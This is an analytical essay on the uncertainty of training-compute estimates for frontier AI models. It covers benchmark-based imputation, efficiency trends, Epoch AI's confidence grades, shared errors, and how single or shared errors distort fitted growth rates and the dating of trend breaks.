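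The published results cover only six models, one of which, Llama 3 405B, was tested twice. It is the only test model above 10²⁵ FLOP, the range that contains all the closed models with imputed values. Its estimate was 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the first test and 4.6 × 10²⁵ in the second, which also left two smaller models from the same family out of the fit. The second test is closer to the situation of a closed model, since the developer's other models usually lack compute figures too. Both estimates were reasonably accurate, but one model is very little evidence about the likely error for GPT-4o or Claude.

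Five of the seven errors are overestimates, and the largest is for DeepSeek-V2, a particularly efficient model. It scored 42% on GPQA Diamond, nine points more than GPT-4, with about a twentieth of GPT-4's estimated compute. The curves overestimate its compute because they don't separate efficiency from compute. If the leading closed developers were as far ahead of the reference models in efficiency as DeepSeek was, their compute estimates would all be several times too high. Fitting a trend would not average out this shared error.

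### An error that grows with time

Suppose that the reference models need C FLOP to reach a certain score, and that better methods and data divide the compute needed for that score by g every year. A model released t years later needs only C ÷ gᵗ. The curve still gives C, so

imputed compute ÷ actual compute = C ÷ (C ÷ gᵗ) = gᵗ

On the logarithmic scale, the error is t × log₁₀ g. It grows by log₁₀ g each year, which adds the same amount to the slope of the fitted trend. The apparent growth rate is therefore the actual growth rate multiplied by g.

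Estimates of g, the rate at which the compute needed for a given capability falls, are high but very uncertain. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined 38 benchmarks into one capability scale and found that g is about 6x a year, with results from 1x to 50x depending on which family of models they used for calibration. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10x a year when post-training is included, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x.

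If compute efficiency improves 10x a year, a model released six months after the reference models would appear to have used 3.2 times as much compute as it did. If it had used 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, its imputed compute would be 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or between 5.7 × 10²⁵ and 2.8 × 10²⁶ across the 80% interval for the efficiency rate. An analyst who kept using the same reference models while actual compute grew 4x a year would estimate growth of 40x a year.

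The error reverses for closed models that are older than the reference models. OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023, about eight months before Llama 3.1 405B, so on this reasoning its imputed compute would tend to be too low. Underestimating compute for early models and overestimating it for late ones both make the trend steeper.

Epoch AI declined to impute a value for Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro because the model came out later than the others, so its true compute was probably lower than its scores would suggest. GPT-4.5 came out in the same month, February 2025, yet Epoch's value for it apparently comes from scores. That value is lower than the hardware evidence suggests. Progress in efficiency can't explain the gap, because it would make an estimate based on scores too high. One possible reason is that the estimate relies on parts of the curves with no reference models, since the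 largest model in Epoch's test was trained with 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Dividing each imputed value by gᵗ assumes that g is constant, which it probably isn't. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of its estimated efficiency gains, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from an older type of neural network to the transformer and to a better balance between model size and training data. Both changes help more as compute increases. If that pattern still holds, efficiency improves partly because developers keep using more compute. A slowdown in compute growth would then lower g as well, and a correction with a fixed g would be wrong at the point where an analyst is looking for a break.

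The error also varies between tests. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) fitted S-shaped curves to the near-highest scores open models reached at each level of pretraining compute, then checked them against later models. The curves fitted later models well on GPQA and three other tests of knowledge and reasoning, but the score attainable with the same compute kept rising on difficult mathematics. Imputation from mathematics scores would therefore go out of date faster.

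The stable curves are hard to reconcile with a tenfold gain every year. They describe the best of many fine-tuned versions at each level of compute, so they may miss improvements that bring typical models closer to the best. Even so, they are a reason to doubt that the time-related error is as large on every test as the overall estimates of g imply.

Questions about obscure facts may avoid the problem, because a model has to store each fact in its parameters however good its training methods are. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested models on such questions and found no detectable change over time in how many facts a model of a given size stores. When Li left out each of 93 open models in turn and estimated its size, the median error was a factor of 1.48, but the 90% prediction interval extends about threefold in each direction.

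However, this method estimates parameters, not compute. Li found that knowledge in mixture-of-experts models follows the total number of parameters more closely than the number of active ones, so to estimate their compute, an analyst would still have to guess the number of active parameters and training tokens.

### Why the method fails for reasoning models

Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 work through a problem at length before they answer, so their scores depend on the compute this takes as well as on their training. A curve fitted to ordinary models doesn't apply to them, so Epoch AI gave no compute figure for o1, o3 or Gemini 2.5 Pro.

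Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that, on a curve for OpenAI's GPT models, o1's score on GPQA Diamond corresponded to about nine times the training compute of GPT-4o, its likely predecessor. The extra training that turned GPT-4o into o1 had probably added less than 20%. Starting from GPT-4o's listed 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, imputation would have given 3.4 × 10²⁶ for o1, while the actual total would be at most 4.6 × 10²⁵, so the estimate would have been too high by a factor of at least 7.5.

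A standard correction would not work, because the size of the error depends on the test and on how long the model is allowed to think. With a budget of 64,000 thinking tokens, the apparent gain of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet over its predecessor was four times as large on a mathematics competition test as on GPQA Diamond. Larger budgets also tended to produce larger gains. Imputation would therefore assign different amounts of training compute to the same trained model, depending on the test and the thinking budget.

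Estimates based on benchmark scores can rank models by compute in the wrong order. Epoch AI estimates that reasoning techniques reduce the pretraining compute needed for a given performance by roughly a factor of ten. GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 on many tasks, so an ordinary curve relating scores to compute would suggest that it used more training compute, when it probably used less.

### The circularity problem

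A compute estimate derived from benchmark scores can't serve as evidence of how scores depend on compute. A chart that plots GPT-4o's scores against its imputed 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP will place the model close to the curves used to estimate that figure. Adding more models with imputed compute would make the relationship look tighter without adding any information about it.

Estimates of g have the same problem. Imputation assumes that a closed model is exactly as efficient as the reference models. If every compute value in a dataset came from one fixed set of curves, the compute needed for a given score would never appear to change, and g would be 1. Researchers must therefore measure g with models of known compute, which are mostly open. Ho and colleagues had enough data to calibrate their estimate on only three Llama families, with four models each. Their central results ranged from 4x to 20x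 a year. Closed developers may have improved at a different rate.

Epoch AI tells users of its database to exclude imputed values from studies of benchmarks and compute, and a column showing the estimation method lets them do so. In its own comparison of GPQA Diamond scores with compute, Epoch AI left the compute blank for GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Imputed values are harder to avoid in the calculation for o1, because it needs a compute figure for GPT-4o and the one on Epoch AI's list comes from test scores.

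Circularity also affects the dating of breaks, because imputed compute values are test scores converted to a different scale. Ho and colleagues found that growth in the capabilities of leading models nearly doubled around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year on their scale. The finding is tentative because their method also detected an acceleration in 38% of simulations that contained none. An analyst who imputed compute from those capabilities, using the average relationship between compute and capability in the Llama families, would see the growth rate of compute jump from about 8x to 60x a year, even if the actual rate had stayed the same.

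## How wrong can the estimates be, and how have they fared?

Epoch AI gives the models in its database one of three confidence grades, whichever method produced the compute estimate. Each grade stands for a 90% interval, so ±3x means that about nine in ten true values should fall between a third of the estimate and three times the estimate. The table shows what each grade would mean for GPT-4's listed 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The third column assumes that errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

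| Grade | 90% interval | Half of all errors are smaller than | GPT-4's range under this grade (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | ±3x (about 0.5 orders of magnitude) | 1.6x | 7.0 × 10²⁴ to 6.3 × 10²⁵ |
| Likely | ±10x (1 order of magnitude) | 2.6x | 2.1 × 10²⁴ to 2.1 × 10²⁶ |
| Speculative | ±31x (about 1.5 orders of magnitude) | 4.1x | 6.8 × 10²³ to 6.5 × 10²⁶ |

Epoch rates an estimate Confident if the developer reported the total or if Epoch calculated it from fully reported inputs. The estimate stays Confident if only the utilization is missing, because the usual range of 30% to 50% can't change the total much. Epoch's example of a less certain estimate, rated Likely, is MedBERT, whose unknown number format could change the total fourfold. Estimates that rest almost entirely on plausible ranges for the hardware and the training time are usually rated Speculative.

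The grade describes the least certain of three entries: training compute, parameter count and dataset size. A model with well-documented compute can get a poor grade because Epoch had to guess its parameter count. Using the grades as error bars on compute will therefore overstate the uncertainty for some models.

### Three error bars for GPT-4

Epoch AI's documentation uses GPT-4 as its example of a "Speculative" estimate, but its list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP labels the same estimate "Low-precision", the level between "High-precision" and "Speculative". The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), a review that the UK government commissioned, used an uncertainty factor of five for undisclosed models, which gives a range of 4.2 × 10²⁴ to 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP for GPT-4. The top of that range is about a sixth of the top of the Speculative range.

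The labels on the list don't correspond exactly to the database's grades. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is also "Low-precision", but Epoch's range for it extends about threefold in each direction, which would make it "Confident" in the database. Epoch estimates 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, and labels the estimate "Speculative". A 31-fold error in either direction would allow anything from 4.8 × 10²⁴ to 4.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP, but Epoch says the model probably took between 5 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁶.

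For GPT-4, the widest interval is hard to take literally. Its lower end is about a quarter of the compute Google used for PaLM in 2022. Its upper end is about ten times what 25,000 A100 chips could do running nonstop at full speed for 100 days. The grade is better understood as a category for weakly sourced estimates than as a calculation about this model. If the leaked account is right, the remaining error is well under a factor of two, so nearly all of the uncertainty is about whether to believe the account. A factor of five seems a reasonable allowance for that.

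### Independent and shared errors

A wide error bar on one model is a smaller problem for a trend than a modest error that many models share. Suppose that each estimate has an error of its own, with standard deviation s, and that all of them also have one error in common, with standard deviation c, both in orders of magnitude. Over n models, the standard deviation of the average error is

√(s² ÷ n + c²)

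With s = 0.3, roughly the Confident grade, and no shared error, the average is typically off by a factor of 1.24 for ten models and 1.07 for a hundred. With a shared error of c = 0.2, the factors are 1.7 and 1.6, so collecting ten times as many models hardly helps. Averaging over more models reduces only the errors that are independent between them.

Estimates of training compute can share an error if they assume the same utilization. In *Vladimir_Nesov's Shortform*, a running series of posts on LessWrong, Nesov gives the rule that an H100 performs about 10²¹ FLOP a month, assuming 40% utilization and 16-bit numbers. Actual utilization varies between training runs, which adds an independent error to each estimate. But if large runs typically achieve 30%, estimates that use this rule will typically be a third too high.

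A figure from Meta allows a partial check. Meta reported 390 trillion operations per second per chip for its Llama 4 Behemoth model, which it trained in 8-bit format on 32,000 chips, as Nesov quotes from the announcement. The rule assumes 400 trillion, so its estimate would have been within 3%, despite assuming the wrong number format. The H100's 8-bit peak is about 2,000 trillion operations per second, so Meta's utilization was only about 20%. An outsider who knew the format and assumed 40% utilization would have overestimated the compute by a factor of two. One run by one company can't establish what is normal, but it is a reason to doubt estimates that combine the 8-bit peak with the usual 40%.

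Estimates can also share a source, so one error can affect several of them. If GPT-4 took twice as much compute as the leaked account implies, the estimate for Inflection-2.5 would double too. The estimate for Claude 3 Opus would also look doubtful, because Epoch describes its training compute as similar to GPT-4's.

Using a common set of reference models has the same effect. On Epoch's list, the values for seven closed models, apparently including GPT-4.5, come from benchmark scores alone. Imputation errors average 2.2x, and they would partly cancel across the seven models only if some were more efficient than the reference models and others less efficient. If all seven were twice as efficient as the reference models, their estimates would each be 0.3 orders of magnitude too high.

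Errors also pass from one estimate to the next. Epoch reasons that Claude Sonnet 4 may be a scaled-up Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and that Claude Opus 4 almost certainly took more compute than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, perhaps as much as GPT-4.5 or Grok-3. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is itself one of the seven models with imputed compute. This is a sensible way to get a rough figure when almost nothing about a model is public, but the three Claude estimates provide less evidence about growth than three separate measurements would.

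### Where estimators disagree

Comparing estimates of the same model shows how much judgement goes into these numbers. In *A Really Big Computer*, George Hotz (geohot, 2023), the source of the earlier claim about GPT-4's eight experts, estimated that training GPT-4 took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, based on 25,000 A100 chips running for about 90 days. His post appeared about a month after the SemiAnalysis article and used nearly the same hardware figures as Epoch, so the match in chips and days is probably not independent confirmation. His total implies 49% utilization, compared with 32% to 36% in the leaked account, and this accounts for most of the difference from Epoch's value.

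The other three comparisons in the table are with a single comment on LessWrong, whose writer worked from clusters and costs.

| Model | Epoch's value and its basis | Other estimate and its basis | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵, leaked hardware and time | 3 × 10²⁵, chips and days (geohot) | 1.4 |
| GPT-4o | 3.8 × 10²⁵, benchmark scores | 1 × 10²⁶, cluster size (LessWrong comment) | 2.6 |
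| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 5.0 × 10²⁵, benchmark scores and hardware | 8 × 10²⁵, chip counts (LessWrong comment) | 1.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.6 × 10²⁵, benchmark scores | 4 × 10²⁵, training cost (LessWrong comment) | 1.1 |

For GPT-4o, the commenter supposed that OpenAI had one building of about 32,000 H100s at its disposal. Three months at 40% utilization with 16-bit numbers gives

32,000 × 10¹⁵ operations per second × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ seconds = 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP

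Another forum user objected that a company short of chips might not use a large cluster for so long on one model, and that the compute OpenAI might have had available is poor evidence of how much it used. The two also argued about data. If GPT-4o had around 100 billion active parameters, as its low price suggested, training it on 65 trillion tokens would take 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, almost exactly Epoch's value, and reaching 10²⁶ would take about 167 trillion tokens. The defender of the higher figure replied that OpenAI could have trained on 30 trillion tokens five times, since a smaller model with more training is cheaper to run for millions of users.

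That is possible, but the objection seems stronger to me. The calculation estimates how much computing a building could do in three months, and there is no direct evidence of what OpenAI did with it.

The second anchor the same commenter named for the GPT-4o figure was the expectation that frontier training compute grows 4x a year. An estimate that takes the trend as an input can't serve as evidence about whether the trend has changed. If growth had slowed in 2024, an estimator who relied on this anchor would have overestimated the compute. Epoch's value avoids this problem because it is imputed from scores, but that imputation introduces its own distortions.

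Part of the disagreement over Gemini 1.0 Ultra comes from conflicting reports about the hardware. One report gave about 77,000 of Google's TPU v4 chips, and another gave 14 groups of 4,096, or 57,344. A TPU v4 peaks at 275 trillion operations per second. At 40% utilization for 90 days, the smaller number of chips gives 4.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is close to Epoch's value, and the larger gives 6.6 × 10²⁵. At the same utilization, the larger number would take about 109 days to reach the commenter's 8 × 10²⁵.

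The near-agreement on Claude 3.5 Sonnet is less reassuring than it looks, because the commenter's 4 × 10²⁵ is in the middle of a range that runs from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶, depending on the assumed spending, rental price, utilization and number format.

### What counts as training compute

Two estimators can also disagree because they count different things. For recent models, the most important case is reinforcement learning. Epoch records fine-tuning separately from training compute, and it treats a phase as fine-tuning if the developer describes it that way or if it clearly starts from a pretrained model. Reinforcement learning seems to meet the second criterion, yet Epoch's estimate of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-5 includes it.

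The apparent growth in compute from Grok 3 to Grok 4 depends on whether it is measured in chip-hours or FLOP. xAI indicated that the two models used the same amount of pretraining compute. A LessWrong commenter put this at 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, from three months on 100,000 H100s, and assumed that utilization is three to four times lower in reinforcement learning. Three more months of reinforcement learning on the same chips would then double the chip-hours but add only about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 30%. Another participant in that discussion had cited 4 to 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP for Grok 4, about ten times Epoch's estimate of 5 × 10²⁶.

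Continued pretraining creates a second ambiguity. A developer can train an existing base model further on new text instead of starting from scratch. In his reply to backslashN, Nesov argues that both OpenAI and Anthropic are probably doing this. Epoch includes the compute used to train any pretrained model that a new one contains, but outsiders often can't tell whether a release has a new base.

Suppose a developer spends 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP on a base model, 3 × 10²⁵ on continuing its pretraining and 1.5 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning. Someone who counts only the continued pretraining gets 3 × 10²⁵. Adding reinforcement learning gives 4.5 × 10²⁵, and adding the base model as well gives 1.05 × 10²⁶. The largest total for this model is 3.5 times the smallest.

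Distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one, is even harder to classify. Nesov suggests that one of Anthropic's Opus models may have learned from a larger model this way. Epoch's rule covers pretrained models that developers use as components. The larger model in distillation is not a component in the ordinary sense, so its compute would presumably be left out of the total, and the smaller model would look unusually efficient.

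Epoch counts 8-bit and 16-bit operations alike, so switching number formats can change a model's training compute total without any change in hardware. According to Nesov, the peak 8-bit speed of Nvidia's Rubin chips is 4.4 times their peak 16-bit speed, while on older chips the ratio is 2. A developer that switched from 16-bit to 8-bit training on Rubin chips at the same utilization would more than quadruple its training compute with the same chips and training time. That would be real growth in operations but not in chips, and an 8-bit operation may do less for the model than a 16-bit one.

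### Anthropic's statement of December 2026

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish gave outsiders a rare chance to check their estimates. He said that people generally overestimate the compute Anthropic needs to train its models, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. He said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier of capabilities, had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, some considerably less.

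The same day, Jared Kaplan, another co-founder and Anthropic's chief science officer, published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). It gives the company's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how well a base model predicts text. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) attributes the statement about 10²⁶ FLOP to Kaplan's article as well. So does backslashN, who quotes "in many cases they used considerably less" and adds that Anthropic clarified on Twitter that the totals include reinforcement learning.

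backslashN wrote that Anthropic's frontier models mostly stay within the limit. Nesov replied that McCandlish had said "Most of the Claude models we released this year", which covers small models as well as large ones. Anthropic's 2026 releases include smaller models such as Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, so most of the releases could be below 10²⁶ FLOP even if the largest models were well above it. Nesov thinks the larger Mythos and Fable models may have used more, and probably Opus 5.5 too.

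One outside estimate for Mythos, 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, is far above the limit. It comes from a contribution to the LessWrong discussion *my picture of the present in ai*, which starts from 300 megawatts of electricity, enough for about 200,000 H100s, and assumes three months of training at 40% utilization in 8-bit format. At the speed per chip that Meta reported for Behemoth, the same cluster would have performed about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in the same time. Both figures are compatible with McCandlish's statement, because Mythos could be one of the exceptions.

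Nesov did revise his guess for the Opus 4.x models. He had thought that Anthropic first trained them with about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 8-bit format, on the equivalent of 50,000 H100s. That corresponds to 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens for each of them:

6 × 6.5 × 10¹¹ × (120 × 6.5 × 10¹¹) = 3.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP

He now guesses about 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens for each:

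6 × 4.5 × 10¹¹ × (60 × 4.5 × 10¹¹) = 7.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Cutting the parameter count by 30% cuts the compute by about half, because at a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, a smaller model also gets fewer tokens. Halving that ratio halves the compute again. To match, the hardware side of his estimate changes from 50,000 H100s to 25,000, running in 16-bit format at half the peak speed.

Nesov had based his estimate of the model's size partly on Anthropic's prices and profit margin. A smaller model would be cheaper to run, which would make the margin too high, so he now assumes that the chips run at about 40% of their potential when serving users, rather than 60% to 70%. The same prices therefore fit two estimates that differ by a factor of four. Nesov chose the new estimate to fit under a ceiling, but 9 × 10²⁵ or 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would also fit.

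His forecast for Anthropic's next large model fell by the same factor, from 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 8-bit format to 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 16-bit. Part of the change in both cases comes from a different assumption about number format. When several estimates share an error, correcting it moves them together.

The statement also casts doubt on compute estimates inferred from capabilities. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the two disclosures, reports Kaplan's view that a developer could stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10²⁶ FLOP, because methods are improving quickly. A Claude model that advanced the frontier in 2026 presumably outperformed Grok 4, which took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP by Epoch's estimate. If that Claude model used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, inferring compute from test scores would rank it above Grok 4, even though it had used less than a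 fifth as much compute.

The disclosure isn't enough to calculate an error rate, because it gives no figure for any particular model and McCandlish didn't say whose estimates he meant. He also said that Anthropic doesn't know other developers' training figures but believes its own training is more efficient, so an overestimate for Claude doesn't imply an equal overestimate for GPT or Gemini models.

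It also doesn't refute Epoch's estimate of 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Claude Opus 4, because Anthropic released that model in 2025, outside the period that McCandlish described. Epoch's range for the model extends down to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If later Opus models stayed below 10²⁶ FLOP, as Nesov now thinks likely, the lower part of that range becomes somewhat more plausible.

Anthropic had corrected an outsider once before, in March 2025, when it told the newsletter One Useful Thing that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model but that future models would be much bigger (Willison, 2025). Both corrections were downward, but two statements from one company are a poor sample, and developers choose which mistakes to correct. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use 10²⁶ FLOP as a threshold for regulating frontier models, so a company has more reason to correct overestimates that put its models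 above the threshold than to correct underestimates. McCandlish's motives were evidently not that simple, since he argued for lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ FLOP and expected the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors.

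## How far does one wrong estimate move a growth rate or a break date?

A threefold error in estimated training compute moves any model's point by 0.48 orders of magnitude. The effect on the trend may be too small to notice in a long list of models, but in a short list the error can make steady growth look like an acceleration.

### Leverage

The slope of a least-squares line is

slope = Σ[(t − t̄) × y] ÷ Σ(t − t̄)²

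where t is a model's release date in years, t̄ is the average release date, y is the base-10 logarithm of the model's compute, and Σ means the sum over all models. If an analyst changes one model's y by δ, the slope changes by

δ × (t − t̄) ÷ Σ(t − t̄)²

with that model's own date in the numerator. The number that multiplies δ is the model's leverage on the slope. It is zero for a model released exactly on the average date, positive for later models and negative for earlier ones. It depends only on the dates, so an analyst can calculate it before making any compute estimate.

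If 12 models are spaced evenly over six years and the fitted growth rate is 4.5x a year, tripling the compute estimate for the last model raises the rate to 4.9x. The last model came out 3 years after the average date, and Σ(t − t̄)² is 42.5, so the slope rises by 0.48 × 3 ÷ 42.5 = 0.034 orders of magnitude a year. With only four models over two years, the same revision raises the rate from 4.5x to 7.4x. In that case, the last model came out 1 year after the average date and the sum is 2.2, so the slope rises by 0.21. The table gives the fitted growth rate after tripling the estimate for a model in other positions.

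| Model whose estimate triples | 12 models over six years | 4 models over two years |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4.2x | 2.7x |
| Just before the middle | 4.5x | 3.8x |
| Just after the middle | 4.5x | 5.3x |
| Last | 4.9x | 7.4x |

Both lists have two models a year, so the difference comes from the length of the period. Adding models helps less than adding years. With 12 models in two years, tripling the last estimate would still raise growth to 5.7x. With a hundred models over 14 years, the same change would raise the growth rate by less than half a percent. A single bad estimate therefore matters little for a trend since 2010, but it is a serious problem for any claim about the past two years.

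A growth rate fitted to only a few models is uncertain even if the compute estimates are accurate. When Epoch AI fitted a line to OpenAI's five flagship GPT models alone, it found growth of 10.9x a year, with a 90% interval from 4.0x to 62.6x. A fit to all of OpenAI's top models gave 5.3x a year, which Epoch considered more representative.

### GPT-4 between GPT-3 and Grok-3

GPT-4 came out roughly midway between GPT-3, whose compute OpenAI published, and Grok-3, whose compute outsiders estimated from public statements about its cluster. Epoch AI's table dates GPT-3 to 28 May 2020. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, 2.79 years later, and xAI released Grok-3 on 17 February 2025, after another 1.93 years. With GPT-3 at 3 × 10²³ FLOP, GPT-4 at the 2.1 × 10²⁵ derived from leaked hardware details, and Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10²⁶, the two growth rates are

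(2.1 × 10²⁵ ÷ 3 × 10²³)^(1 ÷ 2.79) = 4.6x a year

(4.6 × 10²⁶ ÷ 2.1 × 10²⁵)^(1 ÷ 1.93) = 4.9x a year

which looks like steady growth. The next table changes only the value for GPT-4.

| GPT-4's compute (FLOP) | GPT-3 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to Grok-3 | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 × 10²⁴ (three times smaller) | 3.1x | 8.7x | Large acceleration |
| 2.1 × 10²⁵ (Epoch's estimate) | 4.6x | 4.9x | Almost none |
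| 3.0 × 10²⁵ (George Hotz's estimate) | 5.2x | 4.1x | Mild slowdown |
| 6.3 × 10²⁵ (three times larger) | 6.8x | 2.8x | Large slowdown |

Every row uses the same three models and has the same average growth rate from GPT-3 to Grok-3, 4.7x a year. Growth is constant if GPT-4 took 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, accelerates if it took less, and slows if it took more. A difference of 10% from Epoch's estimate is therefore enough to turn an acceleration into a slowdown, although a change in growth that small would mean little.

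GPT-4's position has opposite effects on the two things an analyst might want to know. It is close to the average date, so it has little leverage on a single straight line: tripling its compute raises the least-squares growth rate only from 4.7x to 4.8x. But it is also the point where the two segments meet, so an error of δ makes one segment steeper and the other flatter. The difference between the slopes changes by

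δ × (1 ÷ 2.79 + 1 ÷ 1.93) = 0.88 × δ

A threefold error shifts the difference between the two growth rates by 0.42 orders of magnitude a year, which changes their ratio by a factor of 2.6. So even if the overall growth rate barely moves when GPT-4's value changes, a break near GPT-4 could still be sensitive to that value.

Grok-3 is the last model in the series, so an error in its compute estimate affects only the second growth rate, the one after GPT-4. Public statements about its cluster imply a range of roughly 2.9 × 10²⁶ to 5.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which puts that rate between 3.9x and 5.6x per year.

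Three points are enough to illustrate the mechanism but too few to estimate the trend. A proper fit would also include models whose compute is well documented, such as PaLM and Llama 3.1 405B, and these would limit how much the GPT-4 estimate could change the fitted trend.

The same sensitivity limits GPT-4's value as a test of past growth rates. Epoch AI extrapolated from GPT-3 and found that the largest model by March 2023 would have used about 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP if compute grew 4x a year, and about 3 × 10²⁵ if it grew 5x. Epoch's estimate for GPT-4 lies between the two, which supports a rate between 4x and 5x. But if that estimate could be off by a factor of three either way, GPT-4 would be compatible with any rate from 3.1x to 6.8x, a range too wide to distinguish 4x from 5x.

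### When several estimates are wrong together

An error that applies equally to every model in a list changes the level of the trend but not its slope. For example, in Cottier and colleagues' study of training costs, the cloud-price estimates are about twice the ownership-cost estimates, but the growth rates are nearly identical, at 2.5x and 2.4x a year.

An error that affects only some of the models can change the growth rate. Google doesn't sell its TPU chips, so Cottier and colleagues had to estimate what each one cost. They averaged a manufacturing cost of $2,000 to $3,000 with the $10,000 to $12,000 price of a comparable chip on the market, and arrived at about $5,000 for every generation. When they excluded the models trained on TPUs, whose costs all depended on this estimate, annual cost growth rose from 2.4x to about 3x. The estimate may not explain the whole increase, because the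 exclusion also cut the list from 41 models to 22 and removed much of Google's work.

Recent closed models are the group most likely to share an error in their training compute estimates. If the last six estimates in the example of 12 models over six years are all double the true values, the fitted growth rate rises from 4.5x to 5.3x, compared with 4.9x when only the last estimate was tripled.

A shared error can also grow over time. Analysts who don't know a model's utilization usually assume the same value for every year, but Epoch AI found that utilization rose by about 1.1x a year among the 22 models with known figures, with a 90% interval from 1.0x to 1.2x. If that is right, estimates that assume constant utilization will show growth of 4.5x a year when the actual rate is about 5x. Compute values imputed from benchmark scores can instead overstate growth, because newer models get better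 scores from the same compute.

If developers reported their compute until 2023, and analysts then assumed constant utilization while it was actually rising, steady growth of 4.5x would appear to slow to 4.1x when disclosure stopped. The evidence for rising utilization is thin, and the effect is small compared with the errors that imputation can introduce. But any drift that enters the data when the estimation method changes will produce a kink in the trend at that date.

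### The date of a kink

If the earlier line of a kinked fit is a₁ + b₁t and the later one a₂ + b₂t, they cross at

t = (a₂ − a₁) ÷ (b₁ − b₂)

Now suppose that every model after the break has the same error δ. The later line moves up by δ and keeps its slope, so a₂ becomes a₂ + δ and the crossing moves by

date error = δ ÷ (b₁ − b₂)

The software package *segmented*, a standard tool for finding breaks, uses a similar formula (Muggeo, 2008). It starts from a guessed date and fits two lines that don't have to meet there. It then moves the date by the gap between the lines divided by the difference in their slopes, and repeats both steps until the gap closes. The standard error of the date is the standard error of the gap divided by the same difference in slopes. A smaller change in growth is therefore harder to date accurately, whether the error comes from random scatter or a wrong assumption.

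For a realistic size of change, take the 6.9x a year that Epoch AI found for frontier models released before June 2020 and the 4.2x it found after a kink in 2018. These come from separate fits, so they serve only as example rates. Their logarithms are 0.839 and 0.623, a difference of 0.216. If all the later estimates are twice too high, the error in the date is

0.301 ÷ 0.216 = 1.4 years

| Growth before and after | Later estimates 1.5x too high | 2x too high | 3x too high |
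|---|---|---|---|
| 9x, then 3x | 0.4 years | 0.6 years | 1.0 years |
| 6.9x, then 4.2x | 0.8 years | 1.4 years | 2.2 years |
| 5x, then 4x | 1.8 years | 3.1 years | 4.9 years |

Overestimates in the later data make a slowdown appear later than it was, because the raised later trend line takes longer to meet the steeper earlier one. They make an acceleration appear earlier, and underestimates have the reverse effects. In the last row, even a 50% error in the later estimates would shift the date of a change from 5x to 4x by almost two years, which is discouraging because that change would matter a great deal to a forecaster.

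A single wrong estimate has a smaller effect, which depends on the model's position in the series. Suppose that 12 models follow the break, spaced evenly over six years, that the growth rates are again 6.9x and 4.2x, and that the earlier line is held fixed. Tripling the compute estimate for the first of these models moves the crossing about seven months later and lowers the second growth rate to 3.9x. Tripling the estimate for the last one moves the crossing about four months earlier and raises the second growth rate to 4.5x, because the line tilts up at its right-hand end and down at its left. A program that fits both lines at once would give somewhat different figures, and could also move models near the break from one line to the other.

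The formula assumes that the shared error starts exactly at the break. If it starts elsewhere, for instance when developers stopped publishing their figures, it adds a step to the data. Take the 12 evenly spaced models again, with true growth of 4.5x throughout, no random scatter, and the last six estimates twice too high. A fit that allows a jump finds the step in the right place and 4.5x on both sides of it. A kinked fit can't jump, and two different answers turn out to be equally good:

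- growth of 5.4x that slows to 4.5x, with the kink 1.6 years after the error began
- growth of 4.5x that accelerates to 5.4x, with the kink 1.6 years before the error began

One analyst could thus report a slowdown and another an acceleration, from the same data and with the same quality of fit, when neither took place. (In a list this short, the rule of ten models on each side would prevent both reports.)

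Allowing a jump in the trend doesn't show what caused it. *Estimating and Testing Kinks in Panel Data Models* (2026) explains that a sudden change of level between two neighbouring observations can equally well be a steep but continuous rise with a kink at each end. The two versions match at every observed date and differ only between those two observations. A step in training compute between two releases could therefore be a real burst of growth or the start of an error, and an analyst can't tell which from the chart alone.

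### How errors affect the choice of frontier models

So far the list of models has stayed the same while their compute values changed. Under the top-ten rule, a new value can also change which models are on the list.

Cottier and colleagues prefer the top-ten rule because it depends only on whether the database contains the frontier models, while other rules also depend on how many smaller models it includes. This is an advantage when compute is known, but when compute has to be estimated, the rule is more likely to select models whose estimates are too high.

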